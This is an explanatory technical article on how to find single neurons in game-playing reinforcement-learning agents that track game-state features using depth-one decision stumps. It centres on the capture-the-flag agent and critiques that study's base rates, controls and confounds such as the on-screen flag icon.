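# Finding single neurons selective for game-state features with depth-one decision stumps

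## Game-playing agents, hidden activations and what a selective neuron is

A neural network that plays a video game computes hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers between the picture it receives and the button it presses. Most of them have no obvious meaning to a person, but occasionally one follows a recognisable fact about the game. For example, it may be high while a teammate carries the flag and low otherwise. Researchers call the element of the network that outputs such a number a selective neuron. A quick way to find one is to fit a decision stump, which is a decision tree that uses only one neuron and one threshold, to a recording of the network at play. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did this with an agent that played capture the flag in a modified Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*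 (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in a few lines of its supplement.

### From observation to action

These game-playing agents are trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. At every time step, the agent receives an observation (a frame of pixels or a list of numbers), chooses an action, and sometimes collects a reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that led to more reward in the long run. The agent's policy is the resulting rule for choosing actions. The network receives no labels for features such as flags or teammates. If one of its internal values tracks the flag, this may be a result of training on reward or an accident, and it takes some work to determine which.

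First-person games are partially observable. The current frame shows only what is in front of the player while the game continues elsewhere on the map, unlike in chess, where the current board shows nearly everything a player needs. A standard toy example of partial observability is the T-Maze, where a cue that the agent sees only once, at the start of a corridor, indicates which way to turn at the far end. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) uses a corridor of length 75, up from 10 in the original benchmark. An agent that reacted only to the current observation would have to guess at the junction. To do better, it has to remember one bit of information for the length of the corridor.

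Recurrent networks do this by feeding part of their own output back in at the next step. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write the scheme as two equations:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

yₜ = R(hₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, and hₜ is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next ("hidden" only because it is neither input nor output). The function f updates the state, and the readout R turns the state into scores for the possible actions. The readout never receives an old observation. Anything from an earlier step that affects the present action has to come through hₜ₋₁, so in a network of this form a useful fact that has left the screen must be somewhere in the hidden state. (Some agents, the capture-the-flag one among them, also have an external memory that they can write to and read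 from.)

It helps to see how a single number in that list could hold on to a fact. In a gated recurrent unit, a common design, each element of the state follows the rule

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

where z is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. With z near 1 the candidate replaces the old value. With z near 0 the old value stays. If z sits at 0.01 for fifty steps, about 60% of the original value is still there at the end; if it sits at 0.1, about half a percent is. So an element can jump to a high value when a teammate comes into view and stay high until something opens the gate. The LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design and the one in the capture-the-flag agent, has separate gates for forgetting and for writing.

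How much the memory matters depends on the task, but it can determine whether an agent succeeds. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to reach a destination through moving traffic. The drone received the destination's location for five steps, then no location for forty. A network without memory stalled at about 10% success with three other aircraft present. A recurrent network with 64 numbers in its hidden state exceeded 75% success at each level of difficulty and reached the final setting of ten aircraft.

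A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output, usually one element of a recurrent hidden state, so Conrad and colleagues' 64-number state has 64 neurons. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs at one time step. A recording of a match is then a table with one row per time step and one column per neuron.

### Labels from the game engine

To find out whether a neuron tracks "my teammate holds the flag", a researcher needs to know at every step whether the teammate holds it. Simulated games make this easy because the engine needs this information to run the game, so the researcher can log it exactly, alongside the activations. With photographs or recordings of real life, someone would have to label each moment by hand and would get some wrong.

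A game-state feature is a yes-or-no fact about the game at one step, read from the game engine. Jaderberg and colleagues logged 200 of them, including whether the agent was carrying the flag, whether it had seen its teammate in the last few moments, and whether it was about to enter the other team's base. The last feature concerns the future, so researchers determine its value from the log after the match. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a study of agents in a survival game, lists variables such as whether the agent has crafted a sword, which is already a yes-or-no fact, and the agent's current health, which is a number. To turn a number into a feature, the researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as "health below three", and each cut-off defines a different feature.

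A feature's base rate is the share of recorded steps at which it is true. If a feature is true on 5% of steps, always answering "no" is 95% accurate, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate.

Features also differ in whether the current frame reveals them. In the capture-the-flag game, the screen shows the flag's status, so a neuron that tracks it may be responding only to the display, without using memory. But once a teammate has left the player's view, the current frame no longer shows whether the player saw that teammate recently.

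### Probes and stumps

With the table of activations and the column of labels in hand, there are two simple ways to look for a connection. A linear probe is a classifier that takes all the neurons at once, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results up, and answers "yes" if the total is positive:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b > 0

The researcher fits the probe's weights w and constant b to the labels. The probe reads from the agent without changing it.

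A decision stump predicts a label from the activation of a single neuron. It predicts "yes" on one side of a threshold and "no" on the other, for instance "yes" whenever hⱼ > θ. To fit the stump, we try every neuron j with every useful threshold θ and keep the pair that best separates the labels. Separation is usually measured by Gini impurity, which is how mixed the labels are on each side of the threshold.

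In an invented example, a recording has 1,000 steps, and a teammate holds the flag in 200 of them. Neuron 17's activation is around 0.8 during those 200 steps and around −0.1 during the other 800, so the stump's threshold is set halfway between, at 0.35. The activation falls below the threshold on 6 of the flag-holding steps and rises above it on 10 of the others. The stump is therefore right on 984 of the 1,000 steps, or 98.4%, compared with 80% for always answering "no". Neuron 17 is selective for this feature because its activations form two clusters, one for each answer, with very little overlap.

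Mathematically, a stump is a linear probe in which every weight but one is zero. If a stump can decode a feature from a hidden state, then some linear probe can too. The converse is false, and forgetting this causes a lot of confusion about selective neurons.

### Three questions

Three different claims tend to get mixed up when someone reports that an agent "represents" a feature:

- **Is the feature decodable?** Can a classifier with access to the whole hidden state recover it?
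- **Does one neuron track it?** Is there a single neuron whose activation alone separates "true" from "false"?
- **Does the agent use that neuron?** Would the agent act differently if the neuron's activation were different?

A stump tests only whether a single neuron tracks the feature. If it finds a good neuron, the feature is also decodable from the whole state, which includes that neuron. If it finds none, the feature may still be decodable. Neither result shows whether the agent uses the feature.

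Most studies measure decodability. Conrad and colleagues fitted linear probes to their drone's hidden state on one set of simulated flights and tested them on another. Probes for the drone's position and its distance to the nearest aircraft ten steps earlier scored between 0.72 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect. For thirty steps earlier, the scores were between 0.55 and 0.64, roughly as expected if memory fades over time.

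In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), recurrent agents each received a private fact, one of three possible values, at the first step only. A linear probe recovered an agent's own fact with 100% accuracy at all ten steps. Its accuracy on the other agent's fact started at chance, 33%, and reached 99.9% two steps later, after the agents had exchanged messages. The probe succeeded only once the information had arrived, which is some evidence that it was reading the agent's state. In *SkyNet* (2026), a study of card-playing agents, linear probes beat a constant guess on both hidden-card features for only one of the agent designs.

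Still, decodability is a fairly weak finding. Wang and colleagues left the recurrent part of their agents at its random starting weights, trained only the layers around it, and found that it could support recall over hundreds of steps. Information can therefore be present in a hidden state without having been learned. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses "recover" to mean that a linear classifier can read the state from the policy's features, "and nothing more".

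A group of neurons can encode a feature accurately even if no single neuron tracks it well. Suppose a feature that is true half the time shifts each of 100 neurons by half a standard deviation of that neuron's noise, and the noise is bell-shaped and independent across neurons. The best threshold on any single neuron is then right about 60% of the time, while a threshold on the sum of all 100 is right more than 99% of the time. A linear probe on all 100 neurons would therefore be nearly perfect, but a stump, which uses one neuron, would do only slightly better than chance.

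Two studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, show the difference on the same design of recurrent network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network's state contained the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square. Their simplest probe combined the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, and it did far better than a probe on the raw observation. The plan was therefore decodable, but this result doesn't show whether any one of the 32 numbers would have been enough.

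Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined individual activations in another trained network of this design. The network has 96 channels, where a channel is one kind of neuron repeated at every square of the board. Many channels follow planned moves in a particular direction, so the researchers could read the plan directly, without a probe. This is about the strongest case there is for looking at individual neurons, but the researchers could find no label for 21 of the 96 channels.

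A neuron can track a feature perfectly without affecting the agent's behaviour. If every weight leading out of it is zero, its activation reaches neither the action scores nor the next hidden state, but a stump could still use it to classify the feature perfectly. Testing whether the agent uses a neuron requires changing its activation and observing the behaviour, for example by ablation, which fixes the activation at a constant. Bush and colleagues intervened on the network's state as a whole, adding directions their probes had found to push the agent onto a longer route than it would normally take. At the last layer this worked in 98.8% of attempts, against 27.8% for random directions of similar size. This is good evidence that the agent uses those directions, but each direction spans many neurons, so the result doesn't show that the agent uses any single one.

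### Concept cells

The idea that one neuron might stand for one recognisable thing comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients as they looked at pictures. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their seizures. Of 993 recorded units (some single cells, some small groups that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. The best-known unit responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures. Such neurons are now called concept cells, the name Quian Quiroga used in the 2012 opinion article *Concept cells*.

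The scoring method was similar to a decision stump. For each unit, the researchers varied a threshold on response strength and at each setting counted the hits (pictures of the right person above the threshold) and false alarms (other pictures above it). The area under the curve of hits against false alarms is 1 when some threshold separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 when the unit is uninformative. The Aniston unit scored 1.00. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of seven pictures, and none scored as high.

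Unlike the popular retellings, they also did not mean to imply that a single neuron codes uniquely for a single thing. Some units responded to two different people, and a session of about half an hour covers a tiny part of what a person might see. Because they found an effective picture so quickly, they thought each cell probably responds to other pictures they had not shown.

Researchers also disagree about what these cells respond to. In a recent review, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) discuss a proposal that some of the responses reflect visual similarity between pictures rather than the person's identity. They reject it, partly because the study behind it showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response. The same doubt applies to a "flag neuron" in a game-playing agent, which might be responding to an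 icon on the screen.

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network at every step, which neuroscientists cannot do in a brain. They still observe the network in a limited set of situations, so a neuron that looks selective over a hundred matches may also respond to something that never came up in them. Jaderberg and colleagues compared one neuron in their agent to concept cells. It was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag.

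## The capture-the-flag study and its selective neurons

DeepMind built its capture-the-flag agent to win matches, and the search for selective neurons was a small part of the analysis afterwards. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues released an account of the work in July 2018 and published *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* in *Science* in May 2019.

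### The game

Each team has a base with a flag in it. To score, a player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in place there. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they were carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. If a player from the team that owns the dropped flag touches it, it returns to base immediately. If an opponent touches it first, they can continue the capture. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

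A player's best next move therefore depends heavily on where the flags are. A team can't score while an opponent holds its flag, even if one of its players has brought the other flag home, so someone has to recover its flag. When a teammate already holds the other team's flag, a player may do better to defend or to escort that teammate. The two selective neurons that Jaderberg and colleagues name in their text track these two conditions. An agent has to distinguish these situations to play well, though nothing in the rules requires one neuron for each.

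Training matches were two against two. The map was either a randomly generated indoor maze or one of about a thousand outdoor landscapes, so the agents couldn't rely on memorising a single layout.

### The agent

Fifteen times a second, the agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel colour image and picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. A five-minute match lasts 4,500 steps.

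The image first passes through a convolutional network, a standard design for processing pictures. The result goes to two LSTMs that run at different speeds. The fast one updates its hidden state at every step, and the slow one only once every τ steps, where τ is a whole number between 5 and about 20. Leaving out a few terms, the scheme is:

fastₜ = g(imageₜ, actionₜ₋₁, rewardₜ₋₁, slowₜ, fastₜ₋₁)

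slowₜ = k(fastₜ₋₁, slowₜ₋₁) if t is a multiple of τ, and slowₜ₋₁ otherwise

A linear map turns the fast state into the mean and spread of a normal distribution. The agent draws a random vector from that distribution, and further layers turn the vector into an action and an estimate of future reward (the value function). The slow state produces a second distribution that predicts the first, and training penalises differences between the two. The researchers analysed the fast and slow states together as the hidden state, so a "neuron" in this study can belong to either.

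Thirty agents trained in parallel, playing with and against each other. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, because one result at the end of a match is too little to learn from. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. From time to time, an agent that was losing to another copied the stronger agent's network and reward table, with small random changes to the rewards and training settings. Training lasted two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches.

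The reward table matters for interpreting the neurons. Two of the 13 events are "teammate picked up the flag" and "opponents picked up the flag". Every agent began with a random positive reward for the first and a random negative reward for the second, and the fast LSTM receives the previous step's reward as an input. So, at least early in training, the agent received a signal when each of the two features became true. This signal is less informative than a label because it lasts for one step, other events produce rewards too, and the agent still has to remember the event or check the screen afterwards. But it makes a flag neuron less surprising than if the agent had learned about flags from pixels and match results alone.

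In a tournament with 40 human players, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per match than teams of two humans. According to *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's public summary of the project (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the agents surpassed the average human player after roughly 100,000 training matches and strong human players after roughly 180,000.

### The stump search

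The protocol for finding what the researchers call "distinctly selective neurons" is short enough to give in full:

1. Record 100 matches of the agent playing against Bot 3, a scripted opponent from the middle of five skill levels.
2. Pair the agent's activations with the value of the game-state feature, true or false.
3. Fit a decision tree of depth one to these pairs, using Gini impurity to choose the split.
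4. Take the neuron in that split as the one most selective for the feature.
5. Call it distinctly selective if the stump is more than 97% accurate over all 100 × 4,500 steps.

A neuron can be wrong on nearly 13,500 of the 450,000 steps and still qualify as selective. That averages about 135 steps per match, or nine seconds out of five minutes.

A neuron in the slow state could use up most of the nine-second allowance for error through delay alone. Suppose that τ is 10 and that the feature switches between true and false 20 times in a match. The slow state can't respond until its next update, so it trails each switch by about five steps on average. That adds up to about 100 wrong steps per match, an error of about 2.2%, even if the neuron is otherwise perfect. Neurons in the fast state don't have this delay, which may make it easier for them to pass the threshold. The text doesn't identify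 which state the selective neurons came from.

Step 4 always produces a neuron, however weak its connection to the feature, because some neuron has to rank first. Only the 97% threshold separates a selective neuron from one that is weakly connected but still ranks above the rest. The 2018 paper and its supplement describe no separate matches for testing the stump, so the researchers appear to have measured its accuracy on the same game steps they used to fit it. Neither document gives the features' base rates.

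The missing base rates are a particular problem for "an opponent holds the agent's flag". In a separate experiment on indoor maps, the fully trained agent won close to 100% of its matches against a Bot 3 team. Opponents that lose this often may rarely hold the agent's flag. If they held it on less than 3% of steps, always predicting "no" would pass. The real base rate may well be much higher, but we can't determine that from the accuracy alone.

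The paper's main figure on representation contains some better evidence. For several of the selective neurons, it shows a separate distribution of activations for each game situation, so a reader can judge how much the distributions overlap without knowing how common each situation is. This plot is worth making for every neuron that passes when repeating the search.

### Four neurons against two

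The search found four highly selective neurons in the full agent, including one for "my teammate holds the flag" and one for "an opponent holds my flag". A diagram in DeepMind's public summary also gives the example of a single neuron that tracks "agent is respawning" (waiting to reappear after being tagged).

The four successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many features the researchers tried. The study used 200 features elsewhere, but the description of the stump protocol doesn't list which of them went into the search. Single-neuron codes would be rare in this agent if the search covered all 200 features, but not if it covered only ten.

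Jaderberg and colleagues compared the full agent with a simpler one, which had only two highly selective neurons. The simpler agent had a single LSTM instead of two at different speeds, trained against copies of itself instead of a varied population, and received Quake III Arena's standard points as its reward. They describe the separation of game state into individual neurons as "most pronounced" in the full agent.

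The comparison is weak evidence that the full agent's design produces selective neurons, because the two agents differ in at least three ways. The difference in rewards bears directly on the neurons in question. The standard points give a player zero when a teammate or an opponent picks up the flag, so the simpler agent had no reward marking the start of either situation, while the full agent began training with rewards for both. The extra neurons might have come from the second LSTM, the rewards, or the population, or from the different matches that a stronger agent plays.

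The researchers also trained agents between these two extremes. One had the population but kept the standard points, and another had the learned rewards but no slow LSTM. Running the same stump search on these agents would have helped separate the explanations, but the 2018 text gives neuron counts only for the full agent and the simplest one that learned to play. The counts also seem to come from one agent of each kind, and the cutoff excludes a neuron at 96.9% but includes one at 97.1%, so a difference of two neurons could easily disappear with another training run.

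### From many neurons to one

The researchers repeated their analysis on copies of the agent saved at different points in training. After 45,000 matches, a tenth of the way through, the agent already encoded the features that later had their own neurons, but the information was spread over many neurons. By around 200,000 matches, a single neuron was enough to identify each of these features. The agents had overtaken strong human players shortly before this, though with so few data points the timing may be a coincidence.

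A classifier using the whole hidden state could recover the feature early on, but a stump could do so only later. This could mean that the agent compressed its knowledge into one neuron, or that one neuron improved while the others kept their information. The threshold can also make the change look more sudden than it was, because a neuron whose accuracy rises only from 96% to 98% can cross it and be counted as newly selective.

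Population training also complicates comparisons over time. When a losing agent copies a stronger one, it replaces its whole network, including any selective neurons. The agent in a given population slot at 200,000 matches may therefore descend from a different network than the one in that slot at 45,000. To claim that one network's code changed, a researcher would have to trace its line of descent through the copying, and the supplement doesn't explain whether the saved copies belong to a single line.

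The study did not test whether the neurons are connected to changes in behaviour over the same period. Using a separate method for grouping short stretches of play, the researchers found that following a teammate became very common midway through training. A neuron that is active when the teammate has the flag would be useful for this behaviour, but agents had mostly stopped following teammates by the end of training.

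### Linear probes on the same agent

Most of the study's evidence about what information the agent encodes comes from linear probes. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past (the "distant past", a little over a second ago) to 20 frames in the future, for a total of 200 features. They then fitted a probe for each feature to 4.5 million game situations, the number in 1,000 full matches.

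The researchers fitted the probes with balanced logistic regression, which gives the rarer answer extra weight so that "yes" and "no" count equally overall. They divided the matches into three groups and tested on each group after fitting on the other two. Dividing by match keeps nearly identical neighbouring steps from landing in both the fitting and the test data.

They scored the probes by the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Quian Quiroga's team had used the same measure for the Jennifer Aniston unit. For "both flags are stray", the full agent's probe scored 91%, compared with 70% for the self-play baseline.

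The probes had much better controls than the stumps, as a comparison of the two protocols shows.

| | Linear probes | Decision stumps |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whole hidden state | One neuron |
| Data | 4.5 million situations | 450,000 steps from 100 matches |
| Features | 200 | Not listed |
| Score | Area under the curve | Accuracy |
| Does the base rate affect the score? | No | Yes |
| Test on unseen matches | Yes, in three rotations | None reported |
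| Comparison with an untrained agent | Yes | None reported |

The researchers needed the untrained agent in the last row to see how much of a probe's success came from training, because even a network with random weights can hold information that a probe can read. The same comparison would have been useful for the stumps, since a flag indicator on the screen might drive a neuron in an untrained agent too.

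Judging by when the probes began to succeed, the agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. It learned immediately useful information about flags before information about tagging or its teammate's situation.

### Response maps

The researchers also drew what they call neural response maps. For each feature, they computed one number per neuron:

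response = (mean activation when the feature is true) − (mean activation when it is false)

They then plotted the neurons in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, using a separate layout for each LSTM, and coloured each neuron by its response. The map shows whether a feature changes the response of one neuron or many. A stump cannot show this because it returns only the most selective neuron.

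However, a large response doesn't imply a good stump, because the formula doesn't account for how much each neuron varies. Here is an invented example with two neurons and a feature that is true half the time. Neuron A averages 0.5 when the feature is true and 0.1 when it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases. Neuron B averages 0.2 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neuron A's response is 0.4 and neuron B's is 0.1, so A stands out on the map. But if the variation is bell-shaped, the best threshold on A is right only about 69% of the time, while a threshold of 0.15 on B is almost never wrong.

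The researchers also applied t-SNE to whole hidden states, with one point for each moment of play. Moments with the same combination of flag status, room and respawn state formed clusters, which were less coherent in the self-play agent. Because the clusters come from the whole hidden state, they add little evidence that any single neuron is selective.

### What the selective neurons respond to on the screen

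For the four highly selective neurons, the researchers asked which parts of the picture affected the activation. Their method, gradient saliency, measures how much a neuron's activation would change if one pixel changed very slightly:

sensitivity at pixel (i, j) = |∂h/∂red| + |∂h/∂green| + |∂h/∂blue|

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the derivatives are with respect to that pixel's three colour values. At that moment, the neuron is most sensitive to pixels with a high total.

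The researchers illustrate the result with the neuron for whether an opponent is holding a flag. The pixels it is sensitive to are first on the opponent carrying the flag, and a moment later on both opponents. Once someone has tagged the carrier and the flag has returned to base, they are on the information displayed on the screen. This is useful evidence against the simplest skeptical explanation, that the neuron responds only to a status icon, but it also confirms that the neuron responds partly to the display. However, this is one example from one match, and the researchers chose it.

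Weak saliency is poor evidence that a neuron in a recurrent agent doesn't respond to something. Saliency is the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to the current frame, so it misses the influence of earlier frames. A neuron that encodes a fact entirely from memory could show almost no sensitivity to the screen. An LSTM's outputs also flatten out near their limits of −1 and 1, where even an important pixel may produce a tiny derivative.

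The method also examines only what feeds into the neuron, and the 2018 text reports no experiment on what the neuron feeds into. The researchers use "ablation" to mean removing a component, such as the slow LSTM, and training a new agent without it. They came closer to testing a neuron's effects when they discarded some of an agent's tagging actions without retraining it. This cut its tagging accuracy from 80% to 40% and its win rate against a Bot 3 team from 100% to 90%. The equivalent test for the teammate neuron would be to fix it at a constant and replay matches, and the outcome is hard to predict. In March 2018, a few months before the capture-the-flag paper, DeepMind (2018) described deletion experiments in which easily interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons" in image networks, were no more important than neurons with confusing activity.

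## Recording activations and labelling game states

The first step in repeating the capture-the-flag search is to build the table of activations and labels. The original protocol describes this table in a couple of sentences and leaves several choices open. Each choice can change which neuron the stump selects or how to interpret that selection.

### Which activations to record

An LSTM holds two numbers for each of its elements. The cell state, c, is its long-term store, and the output, h, is what the rest of the network receives:

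hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The output gate, o, varies between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's cell state is 2 when a teammate holds the flag and 0.5 otherwise, so a threshold on the cell state separates the two cases perfectly. The corresponding outputs are 0.96 and 0.46 when the gate is fully open, but 0.29 and 0.14 when it is at 0.3. A search of the outputs alone would miss this neuron because no single threshold works for both gate settings: the output of 0.29 when a teammate holds the flag is below the output of 0.46 when no teammate does.

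It is therefore better to search the cell state for what the agent has stored and the output for what can affect its next action. Jaderberg and colleagues searched the hidden state h, which is the output in their equations.

Some networks have many more activations to choose from. Each layer of the Sokoban networks has both an h and a c, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes, and the agent that Bush and colleagues studied updates its layers three times per game step. With three layers, 32 channels and 64 squares, each update produces 6,144 cell states and as many outputs, for a total of 36,864 candidates per game step. Recording them all takes little compute, but with more candidates, one is more likely to fit the labels by chance. A reasonable default is to record only the last update, which is used to choose the action, and to decide this before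 looking at any labels.

If an agent has a fast and a slow core, it makes sense to search them separately and report which core each neuron came from. If the slow core updates every ten steps, its neurons take at most 450 different values in a match of 4,500 steps. Scoring these neurons only on the steps when they update removes most of the loss in score caused by their delay.

Whether to record before or after a nonlinearity often makes no difference. A stump depends only on the order of the activations, and tanh preserves order, so the same split is available before and after it. (In a 16-bit recording, tanh(5) and tanh(8) both round to 1, so 32 bits are safer.) A ReLU loses information because it replaces every negative number with zero. Even so, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) recorded their language models' neurons just after the nonlinearity in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. The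 nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to be meaningful on their own. An LSTM's gates also act element by element, so the same argument probably applies to them.

### Matching labels to time steps

Some games have no convenient log of their state. For 22 Atari games, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented copies of the games' code to work out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held each object's position, the score and so on. Their software uses these locations to label every frame automatically.

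Each label also has to describe the game state at the moment the engine drew the frame the agent received. In capture the flag, the environment repeats each of the agent's actions four times, so the engine can pass through several game states for every row of the table. Labels that are one step off lower accuracy by only about 0.4% for a feature that switches 20 times in a match, but they mislabel half of an event that lasts two steps.

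To look for memory or anticipation, researchers can shift the labels, pairing the activation at step t with the label at step t − k or t + k. Jaderberg and colleagues did this for their linear probes but do not describe doing it for the stumps.

High accuracy on shifted labels can be misleading because most features change slowly. If a feature switches 20 times in a match, the labels at t and t + 20 differ on at most 400 of the 4,500 steps. A neuron that perfectly tracks the present label would therefore match the future label on at least 91% of steps, without any anticipation. The steps where the two labels differ are informative because a neuron that tracks the present label is always wrong about the future label there, so any success on those steps suggests anticipation.

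Labels about the future also require long recordings. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes networks that use the LSTM state of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents to predict how soon an event will happen. The short slices of play used in training could only supply labels for events up to 34 seconds ahead. Saving whole matches and computing the labels afterwards is simpler.

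### How the agent's own play shapes the data

A recording of a skilled agent contains mostly the situations that skilled play leads to, so it may include few moments when an opponent is carrying the agent's flag. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* Their agents rarely bumped into things or retraced their steps, so they made the agents follow routes chosen by a person.

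*When Does Reward Teach State?* measures how much the choice of recordings can affect a probe's results. Its agents influence a small hidden machine that moves between a few states, and a linear probe predicts the current state from the agent's network. The probe fails if it recovers less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. On recordings of the agents' own play, it failed for 106 of 153 machines. On recordings of random play, with the networks unchanged, it failed for 112, including ten that had passed before. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the main problem was how unevenly they visited them. Most pass/fail results were the same on both sets of recordings, but for one counting task the recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

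An agent's actions can also stand in for the label. An agent that picks up the flag usually runs home. In an invented example, it holds the flag on 15% of steps and is running home on 95% of those, and it is running home on 2% of the remaining steps. A neuron that perfectly tracks "running home" would disagree with "holding the flag" on

0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 2.45%

of steps. It would be 97.55% accurate and count as distinctly selective for holding the flag. This isn't far-fetched, since the capture-the-flag agent's fast LSTM receives the previous action as an input.

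Varying the opponents, teammates and maps is the easiest remedy. Stronger bots will take the flag more often, and unfamiliar maps will change the route home. Random actions also help. Anand and colleagues recorded an agent that acted entirely at random and a trained agent that took a random action 20% of the time. However, none of these methods guarantees that the agent will ever carry the flag away from home for long.

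Researchers can guarantee that a recording includes particular game states by imposing a trajectory. They feed the network the observations from a route that someone else chose, record its activations and discard the actions it selects. If the network takes the previous action as an input, it should receive the action that the player on the route took. To separate neurons that respond to carrying the flag from those that respond to running home, the useful routes are carrying the flag away from home and running home without it. However, the agent may never have met such situations in training, so its neurons may behave differently there than in its own matches.

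Matched pairs give the cleanest comparison. For example, the researcher saves the game at one moment, changes only who holds the flag, and records the agent's response to both versions. For a feature about the past, such as whether the agent recently saw its teammate, the pair has to be two histories that end in the same frame, one with the teammate in view a few seconds earlier and one without.

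Changing only one thing is hard, though. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it accidentally alters something else of interest. For example, moving an opponent to give them the flag also changes their distance from the agent and whether the agent can see them.

### Features that are nearly copies of each other

In Atari Pong, the computer-controlled paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and this paddle, sampled every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play. A trained agent that easily beat this opponent could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, even though the ball was still visible.

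Suppose a stump search on such an agent uses the feature "the ball is in the upper half". If the ball and paddle heights followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the two would be in different halves on about 2.8% of steps. A neuron that perfectly tracked the paddle would then be about 97.2% accurate for the ball and pass the 97% threshold.

If two labels disagree on a share d of steps, a neuron that is perfect for one has an accuracy of 1 − d for the other. This share is worth computing for every pair of features before fitting any stumps, since even 200 features make only 19,900 pairs. Where d is below 3%, the threshold can't separate the two features.

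One remedy is to score the neuron only on the steps where the labels disagree. This can mislead when one object trails the other. The paddle lags slightly behind the ball, so many disagreements come just after the ball crosses the middle, and a ball neuron with a short delay would look like a paddle neuron. Changing the game is safer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The modification overwrites the paddle's position in the game's memory, so the ball and the agent's controls work as before. If activations can't be recorded in a modified game like this, the neuron should be reported under both labels.

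### The flag icon

A neuron that appears to track "an opponent holds our flag" may instead track the flag-status icon on the screen. The published saliency example suggests that the neuron responds to some mixture of the icon and the opponents.

An agent's good performance doesn't show whether it relies on the game state or on something correlated with it, such as elapsed time. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of Pong that unfolds identically every time, with a progress bar added at the top to count frames. During training, an agent that could see only the progress bar did almost as well as one that could see only the game.

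Agents can also learn to rely on displays they don't need. Atrey and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, a maze game, and altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, and making it count down. The agent earned less reward under all four, by varying amounts. The saliency maps barely changed, so they would not have revealed these differences. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a trained Pong agent that kept attending to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The paper also masks parts of the screen to stop other agents from relying on such cues.

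The obvious test for the flag neuron is to hide the icon, but this is weaker than it looks. If the carrier is out of sight and there is no icon, the agent may have no way of knowing that its flag is gone. A low activation would then be correct behaviour for a neuron that tracks everything the agent knows about the flag. It helps to separate three possibilities and choose recordings for which they predict different activations:

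| Recording | Neuron tracks the icon | Neuron tracks a carrier in view | Neuron tracks remembered flag status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag visibly at base, icon shows "taken" | High | Low | Low, if the view outweighs the icon |
| Carrier in view, icon shows "at base" | Low | High | High, if the view outweighs the icon |
| Flag taken out of view, icon correct for one second and then hidden | High, then low | Low | High throughout |
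| Carrier seen briefly and then out of view, icon hidden throughout | Low | High, then low | High from the sighting on |

The last two rows are the most useful, because activation stays high only in a neuron with access to memory. Another option is to show the correct icon three seconds late. A neuron that tracks only the icon will then also switch three seconds late.

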